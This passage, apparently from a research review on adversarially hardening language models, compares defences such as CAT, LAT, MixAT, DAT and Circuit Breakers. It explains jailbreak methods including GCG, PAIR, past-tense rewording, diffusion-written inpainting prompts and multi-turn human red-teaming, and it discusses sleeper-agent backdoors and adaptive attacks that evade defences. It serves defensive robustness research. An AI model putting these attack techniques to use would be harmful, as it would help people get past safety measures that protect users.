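The two groups agree that R2D2 refuses far too many harmless commands and that CAT mostly doesn't. A score of 99% is impossible on 40 commands, but the true figure must be close to it. They also agree on GCG, although a difference of two requests means little. They disagree completely about PAIR, which Xhonneux and colleagues had used to argue that CAT is much more robust. CAT's advantage under PAIR is plausible, since HarmBench's own measurement of R2D2 supports the higher figure, but settling the question requires another run of the attack.

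Whether CAT or LAT is more robust depends on the base model. For models retrained with the KL penalty, *MixAT* reports that LAT had a lower at-least-one rate (the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds) than CAT on Llama3-8B (67.5% against 82.5%) and Qwen2.5-14B (75% against 92.5%). LAT also answered more harmless prompts on both. On Zephyr-7B, CAT had the lower rate, at 67.5% against 97.5% for LAT.

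*MixAT* beat CAT on all six models tested, usually by more than 50 points. This is strong evidence that the gain doesn't depend on a lucky seed or a particular starting checkpoint. However, the results all come from one team, which used one set of attacks and one way of training CAT.

In 2026, other groups repeated some of these methods, but only as baselines for their own. Zhang and colleagues retrained CAT on Llama3-8B and came within five percentage points of the released model's average attack success rate. Hu and colleagues changed CAT's radius, losses and retention term before comparing it with their own method, so they tested a related procedure rather than the published one. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with targeted LAT and confirmed that it makes most attacks much less harmful. They also found that refusals of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests rose from 10% to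 38.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their LAT model answered almost every harmless request. *MixAT* confirmed the gain in robustness but found that the released model answered only 63.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

Retrained baselines are often imperfect replications, because researchers have more reason to tune their own method carefully than to spend weeks on someone else's. On Llama3-8B, the default method in *MixAT* leads the paper's own retrained LAT model by 42.5 points and the released LAT model by 15. *MixAT* reports both results, so readers can see how much of the lead depends on the retraining.

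### Would simpler tests help?

Leo Schwinn, who also worked on CAT, and colleagues (2025) argue for a change of objectives in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. The results above give this proposal some support, because the numbers that different groups could reproduce came from tests with few components, such as exam questions, harmless commands and GCG. PAIR and TAP each need an attacker model, an internal judge and a limit on attempts, and changing any of these can alter the result.

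An embedding attack would be simpler still. It takes a few gradient steps and needs neither an attacker model nor a judge, because the researcher can measure the loss on a fixed harmful answer. The loss is continuous, so it shows small differences between models that a count of successes on 40 requests would miss. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest using such attacks to reduce the compute needed to evaluate robustness.

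The objection to simple tests is that they leave out the attacks that matter, and R2D2 is the clearest example. All three groups measured a GCG success rate of 0% on it. This is the most reproducible finding about the model's robustness, but it is misleading because prompts in ordinary prose easily break the model.

HarmBench's test of copyright requests is repeatable but can measure the wrong thing. A program checks the replies instead of a language model, so two groups with the same replies will always get the same score. Koala 7B, an early open chat model, scored 0% on these requests in all 16 of the benchmark's text tests. That score would place it among the safest models in the comparison, but GCG broke it 82.5% of the time on standard harmful requests. Koala presumably couldn't recite the books and lyrics even if it was willing to.

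Simple tests are most useful for checking whether two teams have built the same model. If the retrained model matches the released one on exam scores, refusals of harmless prompts and loss under a fixed embedding attack, the retraining has probably worked. Testing the model's safety still requires attacks whose results vary more, each run several times, with the settings and prompts saved so that others can see why a result changed.

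## Transfer to attacks not used in training

Researchers who harden a model often report that it also resists "unseen" attacks, but the word covers very different tests. In some, only the harmful request is new. In others, the model meets a kind of prompt that nothing in its training resembled. It helps to sort the evidence by what changed between training and test:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
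| The request | A paraphrase attack on harmful requests outside the training set |
| The algorithm | AutoPrompt suffixes after training on GCG suffixes |
| The form of the prompt | Prose, a change of tense, a translation or a longer conversation after training on suffixes |
| A hidden trigger | A keyword that somebody planted in the model's training data |

For example, training R2D2 on GCG suffixes also protected it well against AutoPrompt, but hardly at all against TAP's prose prompts. Some tests fall between two rows, such as attacking with 120-token suffixes after training on 20-token ones, which is a smaller change than switching algorithms. CAT trains only on shifted embeddings, so every text attack takes a form it did not train on. It protected models much more reliably against GCG than against PAIR.

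### New requests

Transfer to new requests is the easiest to achieve. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 74% of harmful requests when another model reworded them as questions about the past. They then fine-tuned it to refuse 394 such rewordings of 50 requests and tested it on 50 other requests. The attack success rate fell to 24% when the rewordings made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%.

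As a side effect, the refusal rate on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 6% with the smaller share and to 22% with the larger one. This was data augmentation, not adversarial training, but it shows that a model can apply what it learns from a few dozen requests to other requests if its developer knows which form of attack to include in the training data.

### New algorithms

*MixAT* gives the clearest evidence on attack algorithms not used in training. Its tests include PAIR and TAP, which write prompts similar to its training paraphrases but revise them based on the target model's replies. The table gives attack success rates on 40 HarmBench requests before and after training.

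| Attack | What is new to MixAT | Zephyr-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Request | 85% → 0% | 25% → 0% | 15% → 0% | 10% → 0% |
| Paraphrases | Request | 87.5% → 0% | 45% → 0% | 57.5% → 0% | 60% → 0% |
| TAP | Algorithm | 85% → 0% | 47.5% → 2.5% | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 0% |
| PAIR | Algorithm | 97.5% → 0% | 67.5% → 2.5% | 82.5% → 7.5% | 97.5% → 2.5% |
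| AutoDAN | Form | 90% → 0% | 22.5% → 0% | 37.5% → 0% | 17.5% → 0% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Form | 100% → 5% | 82.5% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| GCG | Form | 85% → 12.5% | 47.5% → 22.5% | 70% → 5% | 70% → 7.5% |

*MixAT* attributes its protection against other jailbreaks to the variety of requests and persuasion strategies in the training data, but that variety can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on the paraphrases without embedding shifts, PAIR still succeeded on 92.5% of requests, TAP on 80%, human-written jailbreaks on all of them, and even the paraphrase attack itself on 35%. With shifts alone, as in CAT, PAIR succeeded on 65% and TAP on 40%. Only the combination brought the success rates of PAIR and TAP close to zero.

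GCG is the most successful attack on three of the four MixAT models. Its suffixes don't resemble paraphrases, and training on paraphrases alone gave little or no protection against them except on Zephyr. On Llama3-8B, the GCG success rate after such training was 52.5%, slightly above the original model's 47.5%. CAT reduced it to 7.5%, so the embedding shifts probably provide most of MixAT's resistance to GCG. It isn't clear why MixAT did worse than CAT here, at 22.5%. MixAT trained for fewer updates and made only some of its shifts around plain requests, either of which could have contributed. Part of the gap could also be chance, since the test used only 40 requests.

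The version of MixAT that adds GCG prompts to the training data reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5% on all three models tested, but this result does not show transfer to an unseen attack.

### Prompts written backwards from the answer

Hu and colleagues tested released models trained with several of these methods, including MixAT with GCG prompts, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. Against MixAT's Llama3-8B model, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests and three other attacks on 3% or less. A fifth attack, which they call inpainting, succeeded on 77%.

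Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which learns to fill gaps anywhere in a text. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can easily produce an answer from a prompt but not a prompt from an answer. The attacker supplies the start of a harmful answer, leaves the prompt blank and has the diffusion model propose prompts that could plausibly have preceded it. In this test, the attacker sent 1,024 such prompts per request, and the attack counted as a success if any of them worked.

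Hu and colleagues call these prompts data-specific, in contrast to model-specific prompts such as GCG suffixes, which exploit the peculiarities of one model. Language models learn from much the same text, so a prompt that typically precedes a harmful answer in that text should work on many of them. The paper's own comparison supports the distinction. Among attacks prepared for Llama3-8B, diffusion-written prompts were the most varied and worked on five other models far more often than GCG or Best-of-N prompts did.

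**The two sources of error.** Their training method, DAT, rests on a diagnosis of why hardened models still fail. Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst-case loss *W*, averaged over everything people might type. In practice, it uses a limited training set *D* and an attack that finds some lower loss *Ŵ*. With *q* for the distribution of real prompts and answers, the difference between the intended loss and the measured one splits into two parts:

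$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[W]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat W] \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}[W]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[W]}_{\text{poor coverage}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D}[W]-\mathbb{E}_{D}[\hat W]}_{\text{weak attack}}$$

Hu and colleagues argue that most earlier work improved the attack and neglected coverage. They therefore use the diffusion model to widen the training set as well, then run an embedding attack from each new prompt. With *y* for a harmful answer and *p*<sub>diff</sub> for the diffusion model, DAT minimises

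$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y)\Big] + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

*L*<sub>adv</sub> combines the toward and away losses, and *L*<sub>KL</sub> is the penalty for changing answers to harmless prompts.

**The theorem.** Hu and colleagues prove that the average worst-case loss on diffusion-written prompts, *R*<sub>diff</sub>, can stand in for the loss on real prompts, *R*<sub>pop</sub>:

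$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}| \;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

This requires that the worst-case loss never exceeds *M* in absolute value and that the total variation distance between the diffusion model's prompts and the real ones, averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

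The proof is sound, but it offers little assurance about DAT. At ε = 1 the bound is 2*M*, which holds for any two sets of prompts because averages between −*M* and *M* can't differ by more. The result is therefore informative only if ε is small, and Hu and colleagues don't measure ε. It may be large for whole prompts, since slight differences in word choice accumulate over a sentence. The away loss also has no lower limit, so no finite *M* exists unless the loss is clipped. Hu and colleagues note that clipping would work, but they don't describe using it in training. Finally, the theorem compares unfiltered prompts, whereas DAT trains on the 16 most effective of every 1,000.

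A more basic problem is that the perturbation radius of ten million in principle lets the attack turn one prompt's embeddings into those of any other prompt of the same length. The true worst-case loss then depends on the prompt's length and hardly at all on its meaning, so better coverage wouldn't change it much. In practice, the attack takes only 20 steps on Llama3-8B and can't explore a space that large, so its starting point matters. The diffusion prompts seem to work like MixAT's paraphrases, by starting the search in a more useful place.

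The table shows success rates for Llama3-8B. "Diffusion prompts only" means DAT without the embedding attack, and the CAT row shows results for the modified version that Hu and colleagues trained.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Repeated direct requests | Inpainting | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT, modified | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
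| LAT, released | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG prompts | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's at-least-one rate is less than half MixAT's, and the gap is wider on Qwen2.5-14B, at 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT. But the inpainting attack is a weaker test of transfer for DAT than for MixAT. DAT trained on prompts from LLaDA-8B, the only diffusion model that Hu and colleagues list, so little about the attack is new to DAT except the requests. For CAT, LAT and MixAT, the way of producing prompts is new as well.

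Neither DAT nor MixAT trained on PAIR or Best-of-N, so these attacks make a fairer comparison. On Llama3-8B, at least one of these attacks succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT and on 3% to 5% against MixAT. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 2% against each method. Differences this small on 100 requests could be chance, so there is no sign that DAT protects better against attacks that neither method trained on. DAT's advantage in the overall score comes from inpainting.

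The version trained on diffusion prompts alone, without embedding attacks, lowered inpainting's success rate to 23%, but Best-of-N, which scrambles words, capital letters and characters, still succeeded on 88% of requests. Best-of-N succeeded on 2% or less against every model in the table that trained against embedding or latent attacks. Here too, the diffusion prompts and the embedding attack each seem to protect mainly against prompts like their own, and DAT benefits from both. In outside tests by Chen and colleagues, however, DAT had little effect on CodeChameleon.

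Hu and colleagues don't test DAT on past-tense or translated requests. Those tests would show whether wider coverage helps with forms of language the generator didn't produce.

The other methods still failed against inpainting, which was new to them and succeeded on at least three quarters of requests. MixAT may have failed because its 40 persuasion strategies cover only some of the attacks that can be written in ordinary prose. This is likelier than Hu and colleagues' explanation, that MixAT relies on model-specific attacks such as GCG, because only a tenth of its training samples were GCG prompts and nearly half were paraphrases that don't depend on the target model.

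The 77% may also be too high. A prompt generated to fit a given answer may not ask for exactly what the original request did, and with 1,024 attempts per request, even a few errors by the judge, StrongREJECT, would raise the rate. Best-of-N made 1,000 attempts and almost never succeeded against MixAT, so StrongREJECT rarely scores plain refusals as harmful answers. But diffusion-written prompts may get vaguer replies that are harder to judge, and Hu and colleagues don't report checking any by hand.

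### Old skills in new combinations

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks largely recombine skills from earlier ones. If so, a developer could prepare for future attacks by training on those skills instead of on complete attacks. The hypothesis would also explain why MixAT's persuasion strategies help against PAIR and TAP, whose attacker models may arrive at similar strategies by themselves.

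Dabas and colleagues used an automated process to extract the skills used by attacks in 32 papers published over two years, and to reduce them to a smaller dictionary of basic skills. Language models described these basic skills in readable terms. The researchers then tried to explain unseen attacks using only a few skills from earlier attacks. They report that this worked well, and better as the dictionary covered more skills.

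Splitting the attacks by date makes this a test of prediction. With a random split, the dictionary could include skills that later papers borrowed from the attack being tested. But the cutoff date controls only which papers go into the dictionary. If the language models that wrote the descriptions were trained on text about later attacks, they might describe an old skill in words that also fit a new one.

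The improvement with a larger dictionary is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a list of numbers *a* represents a new attack, the columns of *S* represent the known skills, and *c* gives the amount of each skill, with at most *k* of them in use. The error of the best reconstruction is

$$e(S)=\min_{\|c\|_0\le k}\;\|a-Sc\|$$

Adding columns to *S* can't increase this error, because the best solution with the smaller dictionary is still available. Explanatory power would therefore tend to rise even if the added skills had no special connection to the new attack. A more convincing test would compare the added skills with an equal number of irrelevant ones, or check whether the dictionary reconstructs attacks better than harmless prompts.

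A new attack would count against the hypothesis if it worked on many models and no small set of earlier skills could describe it. Because the hypothesis is only about what is "largely" true, one such attack wouldn't refute it, but it would be refuted if they kept appearing after the cutoff date. Prompts written by diffusion models would be a demanding test, since no person or attacker model chose the tricks in them.

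Dabas and colleagues train models on varied combinations of skills, a method they call Adversarial Skill Compositional Training. They report much better robustness to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, with little over-refusal. This result matters because the hypothesis could be true and still be of little use for training if models trained this way failed on new combinations of the skills they had practised.

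They also conclude that covering more skills matters more than adding data. But a different kind of defence gained little from more varied training attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects and rescales attention heads, the parallel units that make up a model's attention mechanism, instead of using adversarial training. Trained only on plain harmful requests, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and GCG prompts to the training data raised this only to 96.6%, and over-refusal stayed at about 10%. These results suggest that the value of varied training attacks depends on the method and on how hard the test is, though a high average can hide one attack that works very well.

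### A change of tense or language

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also ran their rewording attack on R2D2, using 100 requests from JailbreakBench and up to 20 rewordings of each. They tried the future tense as well, and scored the answers with three judges:

| Judge | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| Llama-3 70B | 21% | 56% | 65% |
| Keyword rules | 34% | 79% | 87% |

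The attack's measured success rates differ between the three judges, but all three show a large rise. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models treat questions about the past as harmless history. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this explanation: GPT-4 counted successes on 53% of requests in the past tense and only 5% in the future tense. But the two tenses worked about equally well on R2D2, which doesn't fit.

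R2D2's weakness probably comes more from the question form than from the tense. The rewording turned every request into a question, and R2D2's refusals depend partly on whether a request is phrased as a command. Asking the same questions in the present tense would test this explanation. The experiment also can't show whether R2D2's training made it better or worse at handling such questions, because it didn't include attacks on Zephyr, the usual baseline without adversarial training.

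Results for OpenAI's commercial models of the time show that a fix for one attack can fail to stop another. GCG suffixes made for Vicuna succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% against its successor, GPT-4o. Past-tense questions, a newer attack, succeeded on 47% of requests against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% against GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

There is less evidence on translation, and it comes from a different task. Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama2-7B to forget the Harry Potter books, with and without latent attacks, then questioned it in Spanish. The original model scored 0.683 for familiarity with the books, the model trained without latent attacks 0.038, and the one trained with them 0.012. Latent attacks helped, but most of the forgetting transferred to Spanish without them. This is encouraging, but Spanish is common in training data, while the translation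 attacks that worry Hu and colleagues use languages that are rare in it. Refusal may also transfer differently from forgetting.

### Conversations over several messages

Most hardening procedures train on single messages, but real users can hold a conversation. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, asked experienced red-teamers to break several defended versions of Llama3-8B through an ordinary chat interface. They used the 240 HarmBench test requests that don't involve copyright. Up to three red-teamers could try each request, with 30 minutes each. An answer counted as a successful attack only if human reviewers and then GPT-4o accepted it.

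For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks that use a single message, including GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN.

| Defence | Best automated attack | At least one of six | Human red-teamers | Average time per human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% | 17.3 minutes |
| Circuit Breakers | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% | 13.9 minutes |
| DERTA, which trains the model to refuse partway through an answer | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 12.6 minutes |

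Of the three, only LAT is adversarial training. It looked about as robust as Circuit Breakers under automated attacks, but human red-teamers broke it on 57 more requests. That difference is uncertain because the group of red-teamers changed over time and their skills varied, but the gap between automated and human attacks on the LAT model is far too large for this to explain.

The number of messages may not have caused the gap, because human red-teamers can also invent new approaches, judge partial progress and change tactics, which most of the automated attacks can't do. Li and colleagues report that 91.6% of the successful conversations took more than one message, but they didn't ask the red-teamers to try with only one. For this reason, they warn against a direct comparison and suggest limiting people to a single message in future work.

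The study also has no undefended Llama3-8B for comparison, so it can't show how much LAT helped. One red-teamer called the defended model stronger than most models they had worked with, while another found it only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3. Several found fictional framing effective, although one thought the model resisted it better than other models had.

Liu and colleagues included a baseline when they tested Self-RedTeam against X-Teaming. Their results suggest that training on single messages gives some protection in longer conversations, but less than single-message tests indicate.

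### Planted triggers

A backdoor is the hardest case because the attacker can choose any trigger and the defender may know nothing about it. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a sign that the year was 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to detect.

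This can happen because the inner attack searches for prompts that produce the bad behaviour, and the outer update trains the model to behave well on the prompts it finds. If those prompts merely resemble the trigger, the model learns to ignore them. It can reach a low training loss by producing the bad behaviour only on the exact trigger, which never appears in training, so every test without the trigger shows a safer model.

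Latent attacks may get around this, because they can produce the bad behaviour inside the model without finding the text that triggers it. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on five models in which other researchers had planted keyword triggers. They trained each model to prefer harmless answers, using DPO either alone or with latent attacks at four layers. A reward model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

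For one of the five models, the scores were:

| | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | 2.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| With the trigger | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |

DPO alone made the model look safe in ordinary use but left most of the backdoor in place. Adding latent attacks removed most of it and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one percentage point. The trigger still lowered the score by 1.7 points on this model and by 3.9 on another, where the score with the trigger only reached zero.

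The experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues doesn't fully support their suggestion that LAT is a solution to the sleeper-agent problem. They didn't know the triggers, but they knew roughly what behaviour the triggers caused, so they could aim the latent attacks at harmful answers. A defender who suspected nothing, or expected the wrong behaviour, couldn't do this. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. They compared LAT with ordinary preference training, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares with adversarial training on text.

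An earlier experiment by Casper and colleagues shows that the best method for removing a backdoor can depend on the data set used to remove it. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024), they planted eight keyword triggers in Llama-2-7B, each of which made the model print a nonsensical string. They used only 25 poisoned examples per trigger among about 20,000 training examples. They then tried to remove the triggers without using them, once with each of two data sets of good and bad answers. Latent attacks worked better with one data set and embedding attacks with the other. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't test which method has worked. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) still presents the removal of unknown triggers as a goal to work toward.

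## Attackers who adapt, and what an attack costs them

Most tests of hardened models use attacks designed before those models existed. A real attacker can study the defence first and look for what it misses, which researchers call an adaptive attack. This limits what a fixed list of attacks can prove. Adding attacks can only raise the at-least-one success rate, so a low rate may just mean that the list was too short. When Hu and colleagues attacked a Llama3-8B model hardened with Circuit Breakers, GCG succeeded on 3% of requests and PAIR on 9%, but Best-of-N succeeded on 56% and inpainting on 92%. A paper that tested only GCG and PAIR could have called the model robust. Neither Best-of-N nor inpainting was designed specifically against Circuit Breakers.

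*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine image-classifier defences from a single conference that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven of them made the gradients useless to an attacker but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. Attacks adapted to this defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

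The other two defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it hid gradients. The second method trained on quick single-step attacks and on images precomputed against an earlier model. It kept 15% accuracy, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much.

Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for technical reasons, one of which is that attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them. R2D2 shows this sign, since PAIR, which doesn't use gradients, breaks it easily, while GCG, which does, hardly ever succeeds. But the sign is weaker evidence for language models. Image attacks search the same small set of pixel changes with or without gradients, whereas PAIR and GCG write quite different prompts, so R2D2 may have learned to refuse only the kind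 GCG writes.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose the most promising attack for each defence and gave it a generous budget:

| Attacker | How it adapts | Budget |
|---|---|---|
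| Model trained by reinforcement learning | Reads the defence paper's methods section, sees each reply and score, and updates its weights | 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case |
| Automated search | A language model revises the most promising earlier attempts | Up to 800 queries for each test case |
| People | See what the agent did and try again | Over 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes |

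The success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

Three of the twelve defences train the model itself. The trained attacker succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions planted in its data. MetaSecAlign has the same aim as StruQ. Its developers had reported that the ready-made attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, succeeded 2% of the time, but the automated search succeeded 96% of the time. A fourth defence, Data Sentinel, fine-tunes a separate detector with a min-max objective. It had missed almost no injections in its original tests, but the trained attacker evaded it every time.

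Automated attackers can also learn to exploit the scoring, as happened during the work on StruQ. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked every successful attack by hand, which makes their results more trustworthy than most automated success rates. They warn against ranking the defences by these figures, because the benchmarks differ.

Human participants and the search both attempted 29 combinations of model, task and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The participants had an advantage as a group, because many people tried each combination and the search ran only once. The best single participant who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%. Most individual submissions failed, with success rates between 0% and 44% depending on the model and the defence.

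Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence can't count as robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, and that developers should try as hard as they can to break their own defences before claiming success. They write that in image research, only adversarial training that optimises its attacks inside the training loop has given meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

Their experiments hardly test this kind of training on language models. They describe the three training defences as learning from existing attacks, and none of the three is R2D2, CAT, LAT, MixAT or a self-play method. The results are therefore strong evidence against relying on a fixed collection of attacks, but only indirect evidence about training against attacks generated during the training itself. A more direct reason to doubt such training is that human red-teamers broke a LAT model on three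 quarters of requests. OpenAI runs adaptive attackers against its own models, but outsiders can't repeat those tests.

### Circuit breakers, tested again

Circuit Breakers had already failed a simpler re-examination. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) shows that the training changes the model as intended. When a harmful answer begins, the hardened Llama-3-8B model's activations quickly diverge from the original model's, starting at the tenth layer. The paper also reports good resistance to an embedding attack with no limit on its size, which succeeded 15.7% of the time on Mistral-7B and 9.6% on Llama-3-8B.

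That result should have raised suspicion, because an attack without limits ought to succeed every time. A lower rate is another of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, ran the attack again with better settings:

| Version of the embedding attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 15.7% | 9.6% |
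| Better settings, same compute | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Better settings and 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

Judging 20 answers gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, but the first improvement didn't depend on extra answers. Schwinn and Geisler also read 20 answers the judge had flagged and found one mistake, on a request where other answers were harmful. Among 20 answers the judge had passed, they found three harmful ones.

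The experiment corrects an exaggerated claim, but it doesn't show that Circuit Breakers is worse than other defences. The same attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models, and Xhonneux and colleagues broke all their own CAT models with an unlimited embedding attack. Such an attack can't rank defences that all fail it, but it is a useful check on the test, since a success rate well below 100% suggests a fault in the attack.

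The attack also requires the model's weights, so its results are weak evidence about models that users can reach only through a chat service. The later result from Nasr and colleagues is more worrying for such models because their attacker wrote ordinary text, although it could also see the probabilities the model gave to a harmful answer.

### Putting a price on an attack

Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignore how much compute an attack takes. They ask whether a determined attacker can break a defence, and would not call it secure if a cluster of GPUs could break it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, reply that real attackers have limited budgets and want a return on what they spend. Forcing an attacker to use a lot of compute could then be as effective as lowering the success rate. Security engineers judge ordinary computer systems similarly, by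 the effort needed to break them.

To measure this effort, Ehghaghi and colleagues give an attack up to ten steps on each request and stop at the first harmful answer. For a budget of λ steps, the risk *R*(λ) is the share of requests that the attack breaks within λ steps. The average compute per request is

$$C(\lambda) = \sum_{t=1}^{\lambda} \big[1-R(t-1)\big]\,c_t$$

where *c<sub>t</sub>* is the average compute for step *t*, and the bracket is the share of requests still unbroken when that step begins, with *R*(0) = 0. Plotting *R* against *C* gives a risk-compute curve. A better-defended model has a curve that rises later, and the compute at which it first reaches 50% is a convenient summary.

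The table gives the compute each attack needs to reach 50% risk on HarmBench, in trillions of FLOPs per request, followed by its success rate after ten steps. The attacks are GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which applies one of eight ready-made templates at random. The compute total includes the target model, the judge and any attacker model. A forward pass takes about 2*PL* FLOPs for a model with *P* parameters and a text of *L* tokens.

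| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 8.2; 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7; 81% | 33.9; 97% | 13.4; 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7; 73% | 38.9; 97% | 22.8; 94% |
| Tulu3-8B, base | 59.3; 100% | 11.2; 100% | 9.2; 100% |
| … after supervised fine-tuning | Not reached; 31% | Not reached; 42% | 52.4; 50% |
| … after DPO | 521.2; 52% | 79.9; 75% | 40.9; 67% |
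| … after reinforcement learning | 503.6; 54% | 72.4; 79% | 25.7; 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached; 36% | 31.3; 98% | 21.2; 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0; 67% | 44.8; 75% | 24.5; 83% |

**Model size.** GCG costs 20 times as much on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest, and its success rate is 26 percentage points lower. The template attack costs less than three times as much on the largest model and still succeeds on 94% of requests. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against expensive gradient attacks but adds little protection against cheap attacks.

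The success rates support that conclusion better than the compute figures do, because most of the 20-fold rise in compute comes from running a larger model. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each pass takes about 15 times as much compute. By the paper's formula, one GCG round on the 7B model takes roughly 150 to 220 trillion FLOPs, so reaching 50% risk took only two or three rounds, compared with one or two on the smallest model.

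The compute used by the template attack is harder to interpret because it depends heavily on the judge. With the text lengths given in the paper, a single judgement would take about 30 trillion FLOPs. For several of the models, that is more than the total reported for breaking the model, so the published totals must count the judge in some other way. An attacker who reads the answers personally doesn't need an automated judge.

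Developers usually release the model from the last stage of training, but the most robust model in the Tulu3 family had gone only through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. DPO made it easier to attack. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then raised the template attack's success rate from 67% to 90% and reduced the compute it needed from 40.9 to 25.7 trillion FLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the later stages contained too few attacks and gave too little weight to refusals, but they didn't test this. They also didn't measure over-refusal, so the fine-tuned version may have refused more requests of every kind. A developer who hardens a model and then continues training should at least repeat the attacks afterwards.

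Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is the most relevant case for adversarial training, because its developers used reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell by 23 points, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%, which shows that a defence can make one attack harder and another easier. Such training doesn't always help GCG, because AdvGame also trains on readable prompts and GCG's success rate fell there.

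An attacker will normally choose the cheapest attack that works. For a set of known attacks Π, the cost that matters is

$$C^{*}_{50\%} = \min_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{50\%}(\pi)$$

The template attack sets this minimum on every model in the table. SafeRL raised it by 16%, from 21.2 to 24.5 trillion FLOPs. The compute needed also varies by kind of harm, which the average doesn't show. Against SafeRL, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% risk on harassment requests as on cybercrime requests, and the model's resistance to harassment requests doesn't hinder someone seeking malware.

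An attacker can also save compute by searching for an attack on a small model and using the result against a larger one. GCG suffixes made on Qwen2.5-0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests against Qwen3-8B, and more compute didn't raise that rate much.

All these compute estimates come from weak attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG for ten rounds with 128 candidates each, which is half a percent of the evaluations in a standard search, and didn't adapt any attack to a defence. A better attack could reach 50% risk on a model where these attacks never did, or reach it with less compute.

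### Attack and defence as models grow

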